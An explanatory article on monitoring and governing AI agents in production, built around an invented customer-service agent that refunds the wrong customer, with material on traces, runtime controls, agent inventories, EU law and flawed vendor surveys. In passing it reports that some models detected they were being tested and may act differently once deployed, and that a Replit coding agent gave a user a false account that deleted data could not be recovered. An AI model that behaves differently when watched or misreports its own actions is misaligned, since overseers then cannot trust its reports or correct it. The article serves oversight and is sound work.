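# Monitoring AI agents in production: why deployment runs ahead of governance

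## What it means to run, monitor and govern an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses which software tools to use and acts on the results. A chatbot can answer a question about a late parcel, while an agent can look up the parcel, cancel the order and refund the customer. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle office work, and often give them access to live databases, payment systems and customer accounts.

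Monitoring an agent means collecting and checking information on what it does in live use, so that someone can act on that information. Governing an agent means deciding what it may do, who is responsible for it and who can stop it. Both take staff and time, and a company can deploy an agent without doing either.

### How an agent works

For years the word "agent" had no agreed meaning. The software developer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter and used an AI model to sort them into 13 groups. In September 2025 he settled on defining an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which the model carries out steps in an order that programmers have fixed in code. An agent's model chooses the steps as it runs, so nobody can tell everything the program will do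 by reading the code beforehand. Many business systems combine the two.

An agent runs in a loop. The program gives the model a task, instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to outside software, for example to query a database, make a payment or send an email. The program carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next call. The loop repeats until the model finishes the task or reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

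Anthropic names customer support, with order lookups and refunds, as one of two especially promising uses of agents. In this invented example, an online shop runs a customer-service agent with four tools, which let it search orders, read the refund policy, issue a refund and send an email. A customer called Joan Martin writes that a £38 kettle arrived cracked.

1. The program passes Martin's message to the model, with the shop's instructions and the list of tools.
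2. The model calls the order search with the name "J. Martin". The search returns one order, a kettle delivered six days ago.
3. The model calls up the refund policy, which allows refunds on damaged goods within 30 days of delivery.
4. The model calls the refund tool with the order number and the sum of £38. The payment system sends the money to the card on that order and returns a reference number.
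5. The model calls the email tool to tell Martin that the money is on its way, and the loop ends.

The order search and the policy lookup only read information, while the refund and the email change something outside the program. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats this difference between read and write access as one of the main factors in how much damage an agent can do. But the two kinds of step depend on each other, since a wrong result from the order search becomes harmful when the refund tool acts on it.

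### What changes in production

Production is live use, where an agent's actions affect real data, money, customers or systems. If the same agent pays the wrong person while a developer is testing it on a laptop with made-up orders, nobody loses any money.

Some agents already work at large scale. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the systems whose builders gave a figure, 43% served hundreds of users a day, and 26% served from tens of thousands to more than a million. About half mainly served the company's own employees. Teams told the researchers that they start inside the company because mistakes do less harm there and colleagues can catch them. Even customer-facing agents usually support a human expert who checks their output. The invented refund agent, which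 pays strangers without human review, is therefore riskier than the typical system in that study.

In live use, an agent also receives inputs that no tester wrote, and the model may respond differently when it gets the same input twice. Some actions are hard to undo, and IMDA's framework counts payments and outgoing messages as irreversible. An agent with a faulty instruction can apply it to every matching complaint, even at night, faster than any supervisor can follow, whereas a clerk who misreads the refund policy makes one bad payment at a time and a colleague may notice.

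### Seeing, blocking, testing and deciding

People often use "monitoring" loosely for everything that keeps an agent under control. This section separates four activities, because a company can be good at one and bad at another.

Monitoring, in the strict sense, means observing what an agent does. In the shop, an employee reads a sample of refunds each morning, and software sends an alert if refunds in any hour reach twice the usual number. Neither measure prevents the refunds it detects. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, uses the word more broadly, for any measurement of a system after release.

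A runtime control blocks an action, or holds it for approval, before it takes effect. The shop might build its refund tool to reject any sum above £50 unless an employee approves it. This is more reliable than writing "never refund more than £50" into the model's instructions, which the model can fail to follow, and IMDA advises companies to build limits into the tool wherever they can. Approval steps have a weakness, since people who approve hundreds of requests stop reading them. The framework suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action, because a very low rate may mean they are rubber-stamping.

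The same software can both monitor an agent and block its actions, as when an alert automatically pauses the agent. It controls a given payment only if it can stop that payment from going through. If it pauses the agent after the tenth bad refund, it prevents the eleventh but has only reported the first ten.

Evaluation means testing the agent before release. The shop's engineers build a copy of the system with invented customers and run several hundred complaints through it, each more than once because the model's behaviour varies. IMDA advises checking the final answer and also whether the agent calls the right tools, with the right inputs, in the right order. Rao and colleagues call such tests valuable but limited, since they mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use. They add that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, and so may behave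 differently once deployed. The shop's tests will fall short for a simpler reason. Its engineers gave every invented customer a different name, so no test covers two customers who share one.

Governance covers the rules, owners, approvals, records and powers an organisation uses to decide what its agents may do. Software can enforce a £50 refund limit, but people have to set it. They also have to decide whether an agent should pay refunds at all, which manager is accountable for its mistakes, and who can switch it off outside working hours. IMDA's framework makes senior leaders responsible for defining permitted uses and limits on data access, and product teams responsible for testing and monitoring. It also asks companies to issue every agent's identity from a central system and link it to an accountable person. Otherwise, agents multiply until nobody knows how many there are or what they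 can access, which the framework calls agent sprawl.

Two companies describe in the framework how these activities fit together. Dayos, a business-automation firm, first scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to decide how much to block and how much to monitor the agent on each type. The agent now handles password resets and similar requests alone, about 60% of the total, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

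Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to handle its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that names the employee records the agent may use and the maximum amount it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against that credential, blocks anything outside it and records the attempt. The director's decision is governance, the block is runtime control, and the stored record can be used for monitoring if someone reviews it. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, so they illustrate a design but provide little evidence of how well it works.

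### How a healthy system can refund the wrong customers

Companies monitored software long before they had agents. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter in its book on running large services, recommends watching four things above all: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how close the system is to full capacity. If the shop's website goes down or its payment system becomes very slow, these measurements will show it within minutes.

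Now suppose James Martin also has an account at the shop and has bought the same kettle. Joan Martin complains, and the agent searches for "J. Martin" as before.

| Step | What software monitoring registers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Order search | Success, 0.2 seconds | The search matched two customers and the model took the first |
| Policy lookup | Success, 0.1 seconds | The model read the correct policy |
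| Refund | Success, 0.6 seconds | £38 went to James Martin's card |
| Email | Success, 0.3 seconds | Joan Martin received a promise of money that will not arrive |

The server is up, the error rate is zero and the responses are quick. The £50 limit does not apply, because £38 is below it. The pre-release tests missed the fault because no two invented customers shared a name.

Monitoring could mistake failures for successes before agents existed. Web software attaches a status code to each response, and code 200 means success. Google's chapter warns that a response with this code can still contain the wrong content, which only an end-to-end test will detect. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a study of failures in the systems that connect applications to language models, argues that common monitoring products make the same mistake when they treat a quick response with code 200 as a success. An agent's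 failure can also appear many steps after its cause. In an example from *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), an outdated item in an agent's memory at step 3 produces a visible failure only at step 18. A check of step 18 alone would locate the fault in the wrong place.

Rao and colleagues distinguish operational monitoring, which checks whether the service keeps running consistently, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether it still works as intended. The shop has only operational monitoring.

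*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent that Wu designed and runs. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, but every automated indicator stayed green throughout each failure. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and a person looking at the output eventually caught about 70% of them. In one case, an error page got into the model's input, and the model turned it into a fluent industry analysis of a "platform crisis" that had never happened.

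Wu's study counted only incidents that the automated checks had missed, so its figures cannot show how often those checks succeed. It also covers a single system with a single operator. It shows that such failures can last for weeks in a heavily tested system, but not how common they are. The study does not make ordinary monitoring redundant. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up, reports that 16 of the incidents involved no misleading text for a user to read. They were faults such as a skipped installation step or a connecting service that stopped without notice.

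Something similar to the invented case may already have happened. *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale* (Amla, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that began approving refunds against company policy. The account is second-hand and comes from an executive at Kyndryl, which sells consulting, so it does little more than make the example plausible.

Monitoring for agents has to check the content of their actions. The shop could compare the account that sent each complaint with the account that received the money, which takes one line of code and no AI, as long as the shop keeps a record linking the two. The same comparison inside the refund tool would be a runtime control and would have stopped the payment. It is harder to know beforehand which comparison to make.

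Errors nobody foresaw take more work to find. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) points out that specialised products already store an agent's instructions, answers and tool calls, but someone must still read them, which is impractical at tens of thousands of interactions a day. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) judges that few organisations can reliably assess the quality of live output beyond error rates and response times. A second language model can do some of the reading, but it makes mistakes of its own. The automated observer in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* produced ten silent failures during its development, including two confident but false reports of faults in a mechanism it was supposed to guard.

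### Two gaps between deployment and oversight

A company that deploys agents quickly can fall behind on monitoring, governance or both. It falls behind on monitoring if nobody watches what the agents do, or if it tracks only their speed and error rates. It falls behind on governance if it runs agents before anyone has set their limits, named an owner and arranged a way to stop them.

In the shop, the first gap means James Martin keeps the £38 until Joan Martin complains again, and the same thing happens to other customers with common names. With the second gap, an analyst notices on Friday evening that dozens of refunds have gone to the wrong cards, but nobody on duty has the authority to disable the refund tool, or knows how, so the agent keeps issuing refunds until Monday. Better records would not have helped that analyst, and a named owner with an off switch can do little if no information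 reaches them.

Rao and colleagues heard reasons for both gaps at workshops in 2025, which drew about 200 outside experts as well as specialists from more than ten US federal agencies. Participants said it was hard to scale up human checks during rapid rollouts and to balance competitive pressure against oversight. These views come from people who work on the problem, but they don't show how often either gap occurs.

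Some lag between deployment and oversight may also be reasonable. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced two coding agents in October 2025 and started to set up central logging and monitoring while the first phase was under way. In that phase it limited access to its own employees, kept the agents away from critical systems and barred connections to external tool servers. These limits partly made up for the incomplete monitoring. The shop had no such protection, because its agent could pay strangers from the first day.

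## What a record of an agent's actions should contain

To catch its wrong refund, the shop needs a record of both the account that complained and the account that received the money. Software commonly stores such information as logs, which are single entries that each include a time and an actor. A trace links the entries for one task in order, from the customer's request to the change in the payment system. Without those links, an investigator has to guess which of the day's thousands of entries belong together.

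### Ten fields and the questions they answer

Someone investigating a wrong refund will ask about ten questions, and the record needs a separate field for each. The last column continues the invented case of Joan Martin's cracked kettle.

| Field | Question it answers | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity and version | Which program acted, with which instructions and model? | Refund agent, version 4.2 |
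| Owner | Who answers for the agent and can change it? | Amy Clarke, customer service manager |
| Person or agent it acts for | Whose request was this? | Joan Martin, account 1182 |
| Task | What was the agent supposed to achieve? | Settle a complaint about a cracked kettle |
| Inputs | What information did the model have? | Joan Martin's message, search results, refund policy version 9 |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | What did the agent request, and what came back? | Four calls, from order search to email |
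| Credential | Which access rights did it use? | A payment login that only this agent has |
| Approvals | Who allowed or refused the action, and on what information? | None, because £38 is below the £50 limit |
| Change in the outside system | What happened to the money or data? | £38 went to the card on account 2093 |
| Time and cost | When did it happen, and what did it use up? | 6.4 seconds, 2p |

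A record should include the agent's version, because new instructions or a new model from the supplier can change its behaviour overnight. If a shop's agent began issuing wrong refunds on the day version 4.2 went live, the shop can check that update first. The record should also include the version number of each document the agent used. The shop may later rewrite its refund policy, and an investigator who reads the new text will misjudge a decision that followed the old one.

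A record should name the person the agent acts for, which developers can easily leave out because the agent's own login works without that information. An approval entry should show what the approver saw and how long the decision took, since a run of two-second approvals suggests that nobody read the requests.

Recording time and cost helps reveal faults that the customer never sees. An agent may repeat one search forty times and still give a correct answer. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and trade sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) warn that checking only the final response can miss such loops. It can also miss invalid arguments, half-finished tasks and correct answers reached through an unsafe action.

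### One refund, step by step

This is the full trace of the refund that went to James Martin. Step 1 is the whole task and records the agent, owner, customer and task from the table above. Steps 1.1 to 1.9 are parts of step 1, and step 1.6.1 is part of step 1.6.

| Step | Action | Arguments or input | Result | Credential | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent runs | Message from account 1182 | Finished normally | – | 6.4 |
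| 1.1 | Model call | Message, instructions, list of tools | Requests order search | Model key | 1.1 |
| 1.2 | Order search | Name "J. Martin" | Order 50417, account 2093 (James); order 50466, account 1182 (Joan) | Orders, read only | 0.2 |
| 1.3 | Model call | Search results | Requests refund policy | Model key | 0.9 |
| 1.4 | Policy lookup | "Damaged goods" | Version 9, refunds within 30 days | Policies, read only | 0.1 |
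| 1.5 | Model call | Policy text | Requests refund on order 50417 | Model key | 1.3 |
| 1.6 | Refund | Order 50417, £38 | Success, reference R-8841 | Refund agent's payment login | 0.6 |
| 1.6.1 | Payment system posts refund | Reference R-8841 | £38 to the card on account 2093 | Same login | 0.4 |
| 1.7 | Model call | Refund result | Requests email | Model key | 1.2 |
| 1.8 | Email | To account 1182, refund on its way | Sent | Outgoing mail | 0.3 |
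| 1.9 | Model call | Email result | Ends the task | Model key | 0.7 |

To notice the error, the shop needs only two of these entries: account 1182 in step 1 and account 2093 in step 1.6.1.

Explaining the error also requires steps 1.2 and 1.5. Step 1.2 shows that the agent searched by name when it could have used the account number, and that the search returned two customers. Step 1.5 shows that the model chose the first. The shop can then find the other people it has paid wrongly by looking for every trace in which a search returned more than one customer, but only if it kept the arguments and results of past tool calls.

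To put things right, staff need the payment reference, the amount and the receiving account. They can pay Joan Martin at once against order 50466, but recovering £38 from James Martin may take longer. They can't unsend the email, but they can see from the record what was promised. If an agent changes a customer's address in a database, the record must also include the old address, or the company must have a backup, so that staff can restore it.

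Step 1.6.1 has to come from the payment system, because a model's description of its own actions is also model output and can be false. For example, a coding agent from Replit wrongly told a user that deleted data could not be recovered. The agent wrote in its email that Joan Martin's money is on its way, and it may well repeat this to a manager who asks the next day. Even the "success" in step 1.6 means only that the payment system accepted a valid request.

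The same caution applies to a model's recorded reasoning. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *Traccia*, a paper on their own company's governance product, argue that a trace should include the chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes on the way to an answer. Without it, they say, auditors cannot recover the reasoning behind an action. This text may help auditors decide where to look, but it can't establish which card received the £38. Their product also stores a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone edits the record later. Auditors can use the hash to detect tampering, but not to tell whether the record was correct in the first place.

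### How software links the steps

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for records of what software does. Its basic unit is the span, which records one step with a start time, an end time and other fields. Each span also has its own ID, the ID of the parent step that started it and the ID of the whole trace. Software can use these IDs to rebuild the tree of steps even when spans arrive out of order from several machines.

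OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows this with Copilot, a coding assistant. The agent's run appears as a parent span called "invoke_agent". Its child spans are a "chat" span for each model call and an "execute_tool" span for each tool call, the same pattern as steps 1 to 1.9.

Step 1.6.1 happens in another system, so it joins the tree only if the refund tool sends the trace identifier with its request and the payment system writes that identifier into its own record. OpenTelemetry also has conventions for passing the identifier through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting agents to tools. If a payment provider ignores the identifier, the shop can still match the two records through reference R-8841.

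Most of the useful content is not recorded by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires a tool-call span to name the type of operation and recommends that it name the tool, but makes the arguments and results "opt-in". With default settings, the shop's trace would contain names, durations and counts of tokens (the fragments of text by which suppliers bill for model use). It would show four successful tool calls, as ordinary software monitoring did. A company can therefore trace every agent run and still have no record that would reveal a wrong refund.

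Some fields have no standard place. An April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation and the data source. It lists no dedicated field for the owner, the credential, an approval or the customer the agent acts for, so companies have to add their own.

The standard is also unfinished. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, Wang (2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Wang advises companies to pin the version they use and test it. Otherwise an update could rename a field, and an alert that relies on the old name would stop firing without any error.

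### When agents call agents or share a login

Suppose the shop adds a reception agent that sorts incoming messages. It passes on Joan Martin's complaint as "refund cracked kettle, J. Martin, £38". If the handoff leaves out account 1182, the refund agent's record shows a request from another program, and the shop can no longer check whether the person who complained is the person who got the refund. If the handoff also leaves out the trace identifier, the shop gets two traces that each look complete and has to work out that they belong together.

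Honeycomb, which sells software for searching traces, recommends two rules for systems in which one agent calls another. Each agent gets its own name, and the calling agent records the call before the called agent records its steps under its own name. The trace then shows the handoff as a separate step and identifies which agent called which, but the shop must still pass on the customer's account number in a separate field.

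Some companies record an agent's actions at a gateway, a checkpoint through which the agent's requests to models and tools pass. Wang, writing for a company that sells gateways, points out that a gateway doesn't record what the agent does inside its own program or any call that bypasses the checkpoint.

A credential is the key or token that proves a program's right to use a system. When several programs share one, the system's log doesn't show which of them acted. If the refund agent, a loyalty-points agent and an old nightly script all log in to the payment system as "shop-service", the payment log attributes every payment to shop-service. Traces can still distinguish the three, but only if all three write them. Revoking the credential to stop one program in an emergency also stops the other two. Each program also gets the group's combined access rights, so the loyalty-points agent can pay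 refunds too.

### Privacy and storage

A full trace includes whatever customers write, and engineers open the tracing system every day. Joan Martin's message might include a home address or a remark about an illness. OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default because of storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access rules for customer data. Companies that want to keep content can put it in the trace itself, which suits testing before release, or store it separately and leave a reference in the trace. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data.

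For the shop, this removes most of the conflict between privacy and monitoring. The trace keeps the account numbers, order number, amount and payment reference, while the message goes to restricted storage with a deletion date. The account numbers are still personal data, so they need a deletion date too.

A company can also remove too much from its records. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a governance system that checks how a company has configured its AI systems without taking in prompts or customers' personal data. Such a system can establish that a refund agent exists and has a spending limit, but it can't detect that the agent sent a refund to the wrong customer.

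Companies may keep only a fraction of their traces to save on storage. If the shop keeps one in ten at random, it loses the evidence on nine in ten wrong refunds. Software often decides whether to keep a trace when the trace begins. The fields that OpenTelemetry says should be available then, such as the type of operation, the model and the server address, do not show whether the agent is about to pay someone. It is safer to decide when the task ends, keeping every trace in which the agent changed something and a sample of those in which it only read data.

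### From a record to monitoring

Monitoring requires more than stored traces. According to Naveed and colleagues, it starts before any data arrives, when a team defines expected behaviour, a baseline for comparison and a range of acceptable values. This is hard in practice, and practitioners complain that they do not know what to measure.

The shop's rule that compares the two account numbers will raise a few false alarms, for example when one member of a household complains about another's order. With a baseline, the shop learns how many refunds it usually pays at each hour of the week and looks for departures from that number. This would catch an agent that starts refunding everyone, but it would miss the Martin error, which doesn't change the number of refunds.

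Rules and baselines depend on someone having foreseen the type of error, so people should also read a random sample. Suppose one refund in 100 is wrong and a reviewer reads 50 a day. The reviewer has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of seeing at least one wrong refund on a given day, and about a 92% chance over five days. If only one refund in 1,000 is wrong, the chance drops to about 5% a day and 22% over five days. Daily samples are therefore much better at finding common errors than rare ones. These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises a wrong refund on sight, which is unlikely unless both account numbers are on the screen.

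A second language model could read every trace, but it can easily produce too many alerts. Suppose the shop pays 2,000 refunds a day, of which two are wrong, and the reviewing model flags 95% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones. Staff would receive about 42 alerts a day, 40 of them false, and would soon stop looking at them. Alerts this unreliable should go into a queue for the next morning, and the few that wake somebody up should come from rules that are rarely wrong.

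Each alert also needs a person and a permitted action. For the refund agent, the shop might write down the following.

| Trigger | Who responds | What that person may do |
|---|---|---|
| A refund goes to an account other than the complainant's | Duty manager, at any hour | Switch off the refund tool while the agent goes on answering questions |
| Refunds in one hour reach twice the usual number | Duty manager, at any hour | Hold further refunds for approval |
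| The payment system shows a refund under the agent's login that matches no trace | Security engineer on call | Revoke the login |
| The reviewing model gives a refund a poor score | Customer service team, next morning | Correct the case and suggest a new rule |

The third alert starts from the financial record and looks for a matching trace, so it can expose a fault in the tracing or another program using the agent's login.

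With such a list, the analyst who spots wrong refunds on a Friday evening knows whom to call, and the duty manager has the authority to stop the refunds. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asks for a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It observes that companies often offer an organisational chart instead as proof of human oversight. Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI* reports that IBM recommends that no agent go live unless it is "registered, owned, observable and stoppable".

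A company with hundreds of agents cannot give each one a duty manager. According to the same article, the research firm Gartner advises matching controls to an agent's autonomy, which can range from only observing to acting alone. By that standard, the refund agent needs the full set of controls, and an agent that summarises meetings needs far fewer.

Few people have measured how well monitoring works. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. For generative AI, most of the evidence comes from trade publications and vendors' claims. The review finds that tools automate detection far better than investigation and response, which still depend heavily on people. The case for naming a responder therefore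 rests more on reasoning and experience than on measured results.

### Knowing about every agent

Even excellent traces cover only the agents that write them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), an article from an industry association, distinguishes operational visibility from assurance-grade oversight. A company has operational visibility if its teams have a reasonable sense of what is running, which can be enough to deploy, troubleshoot and routinely manage agents. Assurance-grade oversight requires confidence that the company has identified every agent, authorised or not, set its limits and placed it under some form of control.

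The difference matters because many companies do not check every action. They let agents work within limits and step in when something looks abnormal, which fails when nobody has set an agent's limits. Suppose an employee in the shop's marketing team connects an office assistant to the payment system to send goodwill payments. The refund agent's traces contain nothing about the assistant. If the payments go wrong, the people who respond may have no record of what triggered them, which systems the assistant touched or who owns it. The Alliance adds that such agents can inherit access rights through existing tools and service accounts, so the assistant may never have needed anyone's permission to pay customers.

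Traces alone cannot prove that an agent inventory is complete. The shop also has to search other sources, such as the logins in its payment and database logs, the bills from model suppliers and the automation features in its office software. Bandara and colleagues suggest scanning existing trace records for unregistered AI systems and adding them to the inventory automatically. This would find an agent whose developers switched on tracing but skipped registration, but not the marketing assistant if it writes no traces. The shop can therefore only be more or less confident that its inventory is complete, and the Alliance does not say how much confidence is enough.

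### What law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act sets logging and monitoring duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in employment decisions, education, credit, insurance and law enforcement. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before most were due to start on 2 August 2026, mainly because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. Another law firm, Steptoe, specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the Act's three articles on logs and on monitoring by users.

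artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the first of these. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. For most systems the Act does not specify which data to record, as the appliedAI Institute notes. Article 12 sets a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must show the period of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The provider of a high-risk agent will have to work out for itself that a useful log also needs tool arguments and effects on outside systems.

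Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep its logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the companies that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. A company that rents an agent from a supplier should therefore settle in the contract who holds the logs and how quickly it can get them. In Wu's study, the failure that took longest to notice went undetected for 60 days, so six months of logs would have covered it.

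Beyond storage, Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use, so someone must know how to suspend it. They must report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial law already imposes on them.

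If a shop sells in the EU, its refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk categories, so these articles would not bind the shop even in 2028. A separate duty, which has applied to new systems since August 2026, requires the shop to tell customers that they are dealing with AI.

Singapore's framework already covers such an agent, but it is voluntary guidance. IMDA advises linking each agent's identity to an accountable person, which corresponds to the first two fields of the record. It also advises testing an agent's tool calls before release. A company that wants to repeat that check on live refunds has to turn on recording of the tool calls' arguments and results.

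## Surveys of how many agents are monitored and how many firms report incidents

No public register lists the AI agents that companies run, so estimates of how many go unmonitored come from surveys of managers, who put the share at about half. The share of firms reporting an agent-related incident ranges from one in five to nearly nine in ten. Companies that sell software for securing or monitoring agents paid for all of these surveys.

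### Gravitee's figure of about half

Gravitee, which sells software that controls how AI agents connect to other programs, commissioned the polling firm Opinion Matters to survey 750 technology leaders in the US and UK in December 2025. Gravitee reported in a press release that 47% of agents were "not actively monitored and not secured". CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026), a news story on the same survey, gave the average as 53%.

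The two figures add up to 100%, so somebody has probably mistaken the share of agents that firms monitor for the share that they don't. Later accounts of the survey disagree about which figure is the monitored share. AI CERTs quotes Gravitee as finding that 47.1% of agents are monitored or secured, which agrees with CSO Online. nocode.tech's *88% of Companies Have Already Seen AI Agent Security Failures* (2026), an opinion piece, puts average monitoring coverage at 52%, which is closer to the press release.

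Figures for single industries have the same problem. Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) lists the share of "unmonitored" agents in five industries, from 42% in healthcare to 50% in manufacturing. The five figures average 47%, so they probably come from the same survey answers and contain the same mistake, if there is one. A reversed label would matter here because healthcare firms also reported the most incidents. If Gravitee's label is right, they monitor the largest share of their agents, but if it is reversed, they monitor the smallest. For all industries together, a reversed label would matter little, since 47% and 53% are both about half.

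The reported sample size also varies. Gravitee and CSO Online give 750 respondents, while AI CERTs and nocode.tech give 919 organisations. SidClaw's *88% of orgs had AI agent incidents* gives more than 900 executives and technical practitioners. Gravitee may have added a second group of about 170 practitioners for its full report, but this is a guess.

The sources also word the category differently, which is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. If a firm keeps full traces of an agent but gives it far too much access, the agent counts under CSO Online's wording, "not monitored and secured", but not under the press release's, "not monitored and not secured", because it is monitored but not secured. In its release on industries, Gravitee described half the agents in manufacturing and telecommunications as "operating entirely unmonitored", which is a stronger claim than either.

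None of these wordings defines monitoring. The invented shop's software monitoring missed the mistaken refund, but a manager there could truthfully have told Opinion Matters that the shop monitors its agent.

### From 750 answers to millions of agents

Gravitee also estimated that large firms in the US and UK run three million agents, of which 1.5 million are "at risk of going rogue". According to CSO Online, the three million figure is based on official estimates of 8,250 British and 77,000 American businesses with at least 250 employees, and on the average of 36.9 agents per business that respondents reported.

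- 8,250 + 77,000 = 85,250 businesses
- 85,250 × 36.9 = about 3.1 million agents
- 47% of 3.1 million = about 1.5 million unmonitored agents
- 53% of 3.1 million = about 1.7 million unmonitored agents

The headline figure of 1.5 million therefore goes with 47%, although the story under CSO Online's headline gives 53%.

The multiplication assumes that the 85,250 businesses have as many agents on average as those surveyed. A poll about AI agents may well attract firms that use them. In a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, only 38% of respondents worked for organisations that had fully or partly adopted agentic AI, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. If 38% of the 85,250 businesses had 36.9 agents each and the others had none, the total would be about 1.2 million.

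Applying the 53% to that total raises a separate problem. CSO Online describes the figure as a mean percentage, which suggests that each respondent estimated the share of unmonitored agents at one firm and Gravitee averaged the answers. Such an average gives a firm with ten agents the same weight as a firm with thousands, so it can differ widely from the share of all agents that are unmonitored.

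| | Agents | Monitored agents | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Large firm | 190 | 19 | 10% |
| Average of the two percentages | – | – | 50% |
| Both firms together | 200 | 28 | 14% |

The average can also understate the share of agents that are monitored. If the small firm monitors one agent in ten and the large firm monitors 171 of its 190, the average is still 50%, but the two firms together monitor 86% of their agents. Among 3.1 million agents, the earlier case would leave about 2.7 million unmonitored and this one about 430,000. Both figures fit an average of 50%, though neither is an estimate of the real number. To find the real share, a pollster would have to ask each firm how many agents it has and how many it monitors, then add up the answers.

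About six months later, Gravitee announced that the number of agents had risen to 7.2 million, according to CIO Influence's *New data shows 7+ million AI agents already at large*. Opinion Matters had again polled 750 executives. If the number of businesses stayed the same, the average number of agents per business must have risen from 36.9 to about 84. Across 750 firms, that is some 35,700 more agents, and ten firms adding about 3,600 each could account for all of them. The median, which is the number at the middle firm when firms are ranked by agent count, would show whether typical firms had changed too.

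### Agents that companies did not know they had

A manager can't say what share of a firm's agents are monitored without knowing how many there are. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) is based on an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Of these, 82% said their organisation had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and half of that group said this had happened more than once. The agents turned up most often among internal scripts and automations, and on platforms where employees build their own AI assistants.

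In its press release, the Cloud Security Alliance restated this as 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents. But respondents were reporting agents they had discovered, and so already knew about. The figure also partly reflects how many firms search, since a firm that never searches discovers nothing. It is still good evidence that inventories are often incomplete, because each discovered agent had been running without being listed.

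In the same survey, 68% of respondents expressed high confidence in their visibility into their agents. Since 82% had found agents they had not known about, at least half of the respondents must be in both groups. The Alliance calls this a contradiction. Some of these firms may have become confident because they had just searched thoroughly, but confidence is harder to justify at a firm that keeps finding new agents.

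AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that 21.1% of 750 respondents did not know whether employees were using unsanctioned tools to create agents. Osterman Research, a market research firm, conducted the survey for AvePoint, which sells data-governance software. The respondents were responsible for information management, data security or AI programmes. About a third worked in healthcare, a third in finance or insurance and a third in government, so the results are weak evidence about shops or manufacturers.

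*The State of AI 2026* (2026), Osterman Research's summary of the study on its website, describes this group as organisations "unable to account for unsanctioned agent activity". That overstates the finding, because a manager who answers "don't know" may have a colleague in the security team who does, and the answer is more careful than a confident guess. AvePoint also writes that the ability to observe agents "is collapsing", but it gives no earlier figure for agents. The only rise it reports is for AI assistants, where the share of "don't know" answers went from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026.

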